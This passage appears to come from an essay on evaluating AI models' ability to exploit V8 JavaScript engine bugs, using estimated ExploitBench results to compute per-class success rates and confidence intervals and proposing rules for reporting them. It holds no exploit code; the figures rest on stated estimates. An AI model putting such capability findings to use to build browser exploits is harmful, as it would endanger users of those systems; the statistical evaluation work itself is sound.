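ExploitBench's results can illustrate the difficulty, although its group sizes have to be estimated. Lee and Brumley chart the number of runs by subsystem: 359 for WebAssembly, 226 for JIT compilers, 102 for JavaScript features and 321 for other bugs. If each bug had about the same number of runs, the 41 bugs divide into roughly 15, 9, 4 and 13. The next table also relies on two unconfirmed assumptions, that the "other" bugs are the historical group and that the compiler successes all fall in the JIT group.

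| Group | Bugs (estimated) | Code execution by Mythos Preview | Success rate | 95% range for the true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebAssembly | 15 | 6 | 40% | 16–68% |
| JIT compilers | 9 | 3 | 33% | 7–70% |
| JavaScript features | 4 | 0 | 0% | 0–53% |
| Historical | 13 | 9 | 69% | 39–91% |

The upper limit in the JavaScript row comes from the formula above, and the other three ranges come from the standard exact method for a proportion.

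These ranges overlap so much that Mythos Preview might be equally good at WebAssembly and compiler bugs, or several times better at one. Lee and Brumley conclude that the kind of bug no longer predicts its success. They may be right, but nine compiler bugs are too few to establish that.

The evidence for the public models is stronger. GPT-5.5 gained primitives from 13 of the 41 bugs, but apparently from none of the nine or so compiler bugs. If its successes had been spread at random, the chance of all nine compiler bugs being among its 28 failures would be about 2% (C(28,9)/C(41,9)). This result depends on the estimated number of compiler bugs and on whether the historical group contains any.

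With smaller groups, even a large difference can be due to chance. Suppose an agent solves none of three garbage collection bugs and six of ten range errors. If the cause made no difference, there would still be about a 12% chance that all three garbage collection bugs were among its seven failures.

### A rule for reporting results by class

An evaluator who reports results by root cause should give the number of different bugs in each class, the number solved, and the 95% range for the true solve rate. A class with no bugs should be marked "untested" rather than 0%. Bugs with unknown causes need their own row, because leaving them out can change the apparent mix of causes.

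Before claiming that a class of bugs is out of an agent's reach, the evaluator should choose the highest success rate, *t*, that would still count as out of reach. If the agent fails on every bug, the evaluator needs to have tested at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *t*) bugs, rounded up, to support the claim at 95% confidence. That is 29 bugs for a *t* of 10% and 11 bugs for a *t* of 25%.

Testing all 13 classes at the 10% level would take 377 bugs, about twice as many as ExploitGym has for V8. At the 25% level, 143 would be enough, but only if they were spread evenly across the classes and the evaluator had a browser for the embedder bugs. If a class is too small, the evaluator can merge it with a related one, such as dependencies with side-effect modelling. The evaluator has to decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise it is easy to choose a grouping that produces a difference.

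Evaluators should also report the level of success each number measures, the information supplied, the defences and how they confirmed which bug the agent used. For example, they could report that GPT-5.5 built primitives from 0 of about 9 compiler bugs in ExploitBench, with the fix supplied and the V8 sandbox on, and that its true rate could be up to 28%. This is a much narrower claim than saying that the model can't exploit compiler bugs. GPT-5.4's success on the Maglev bug already gives a reason to doubt the broader claim.
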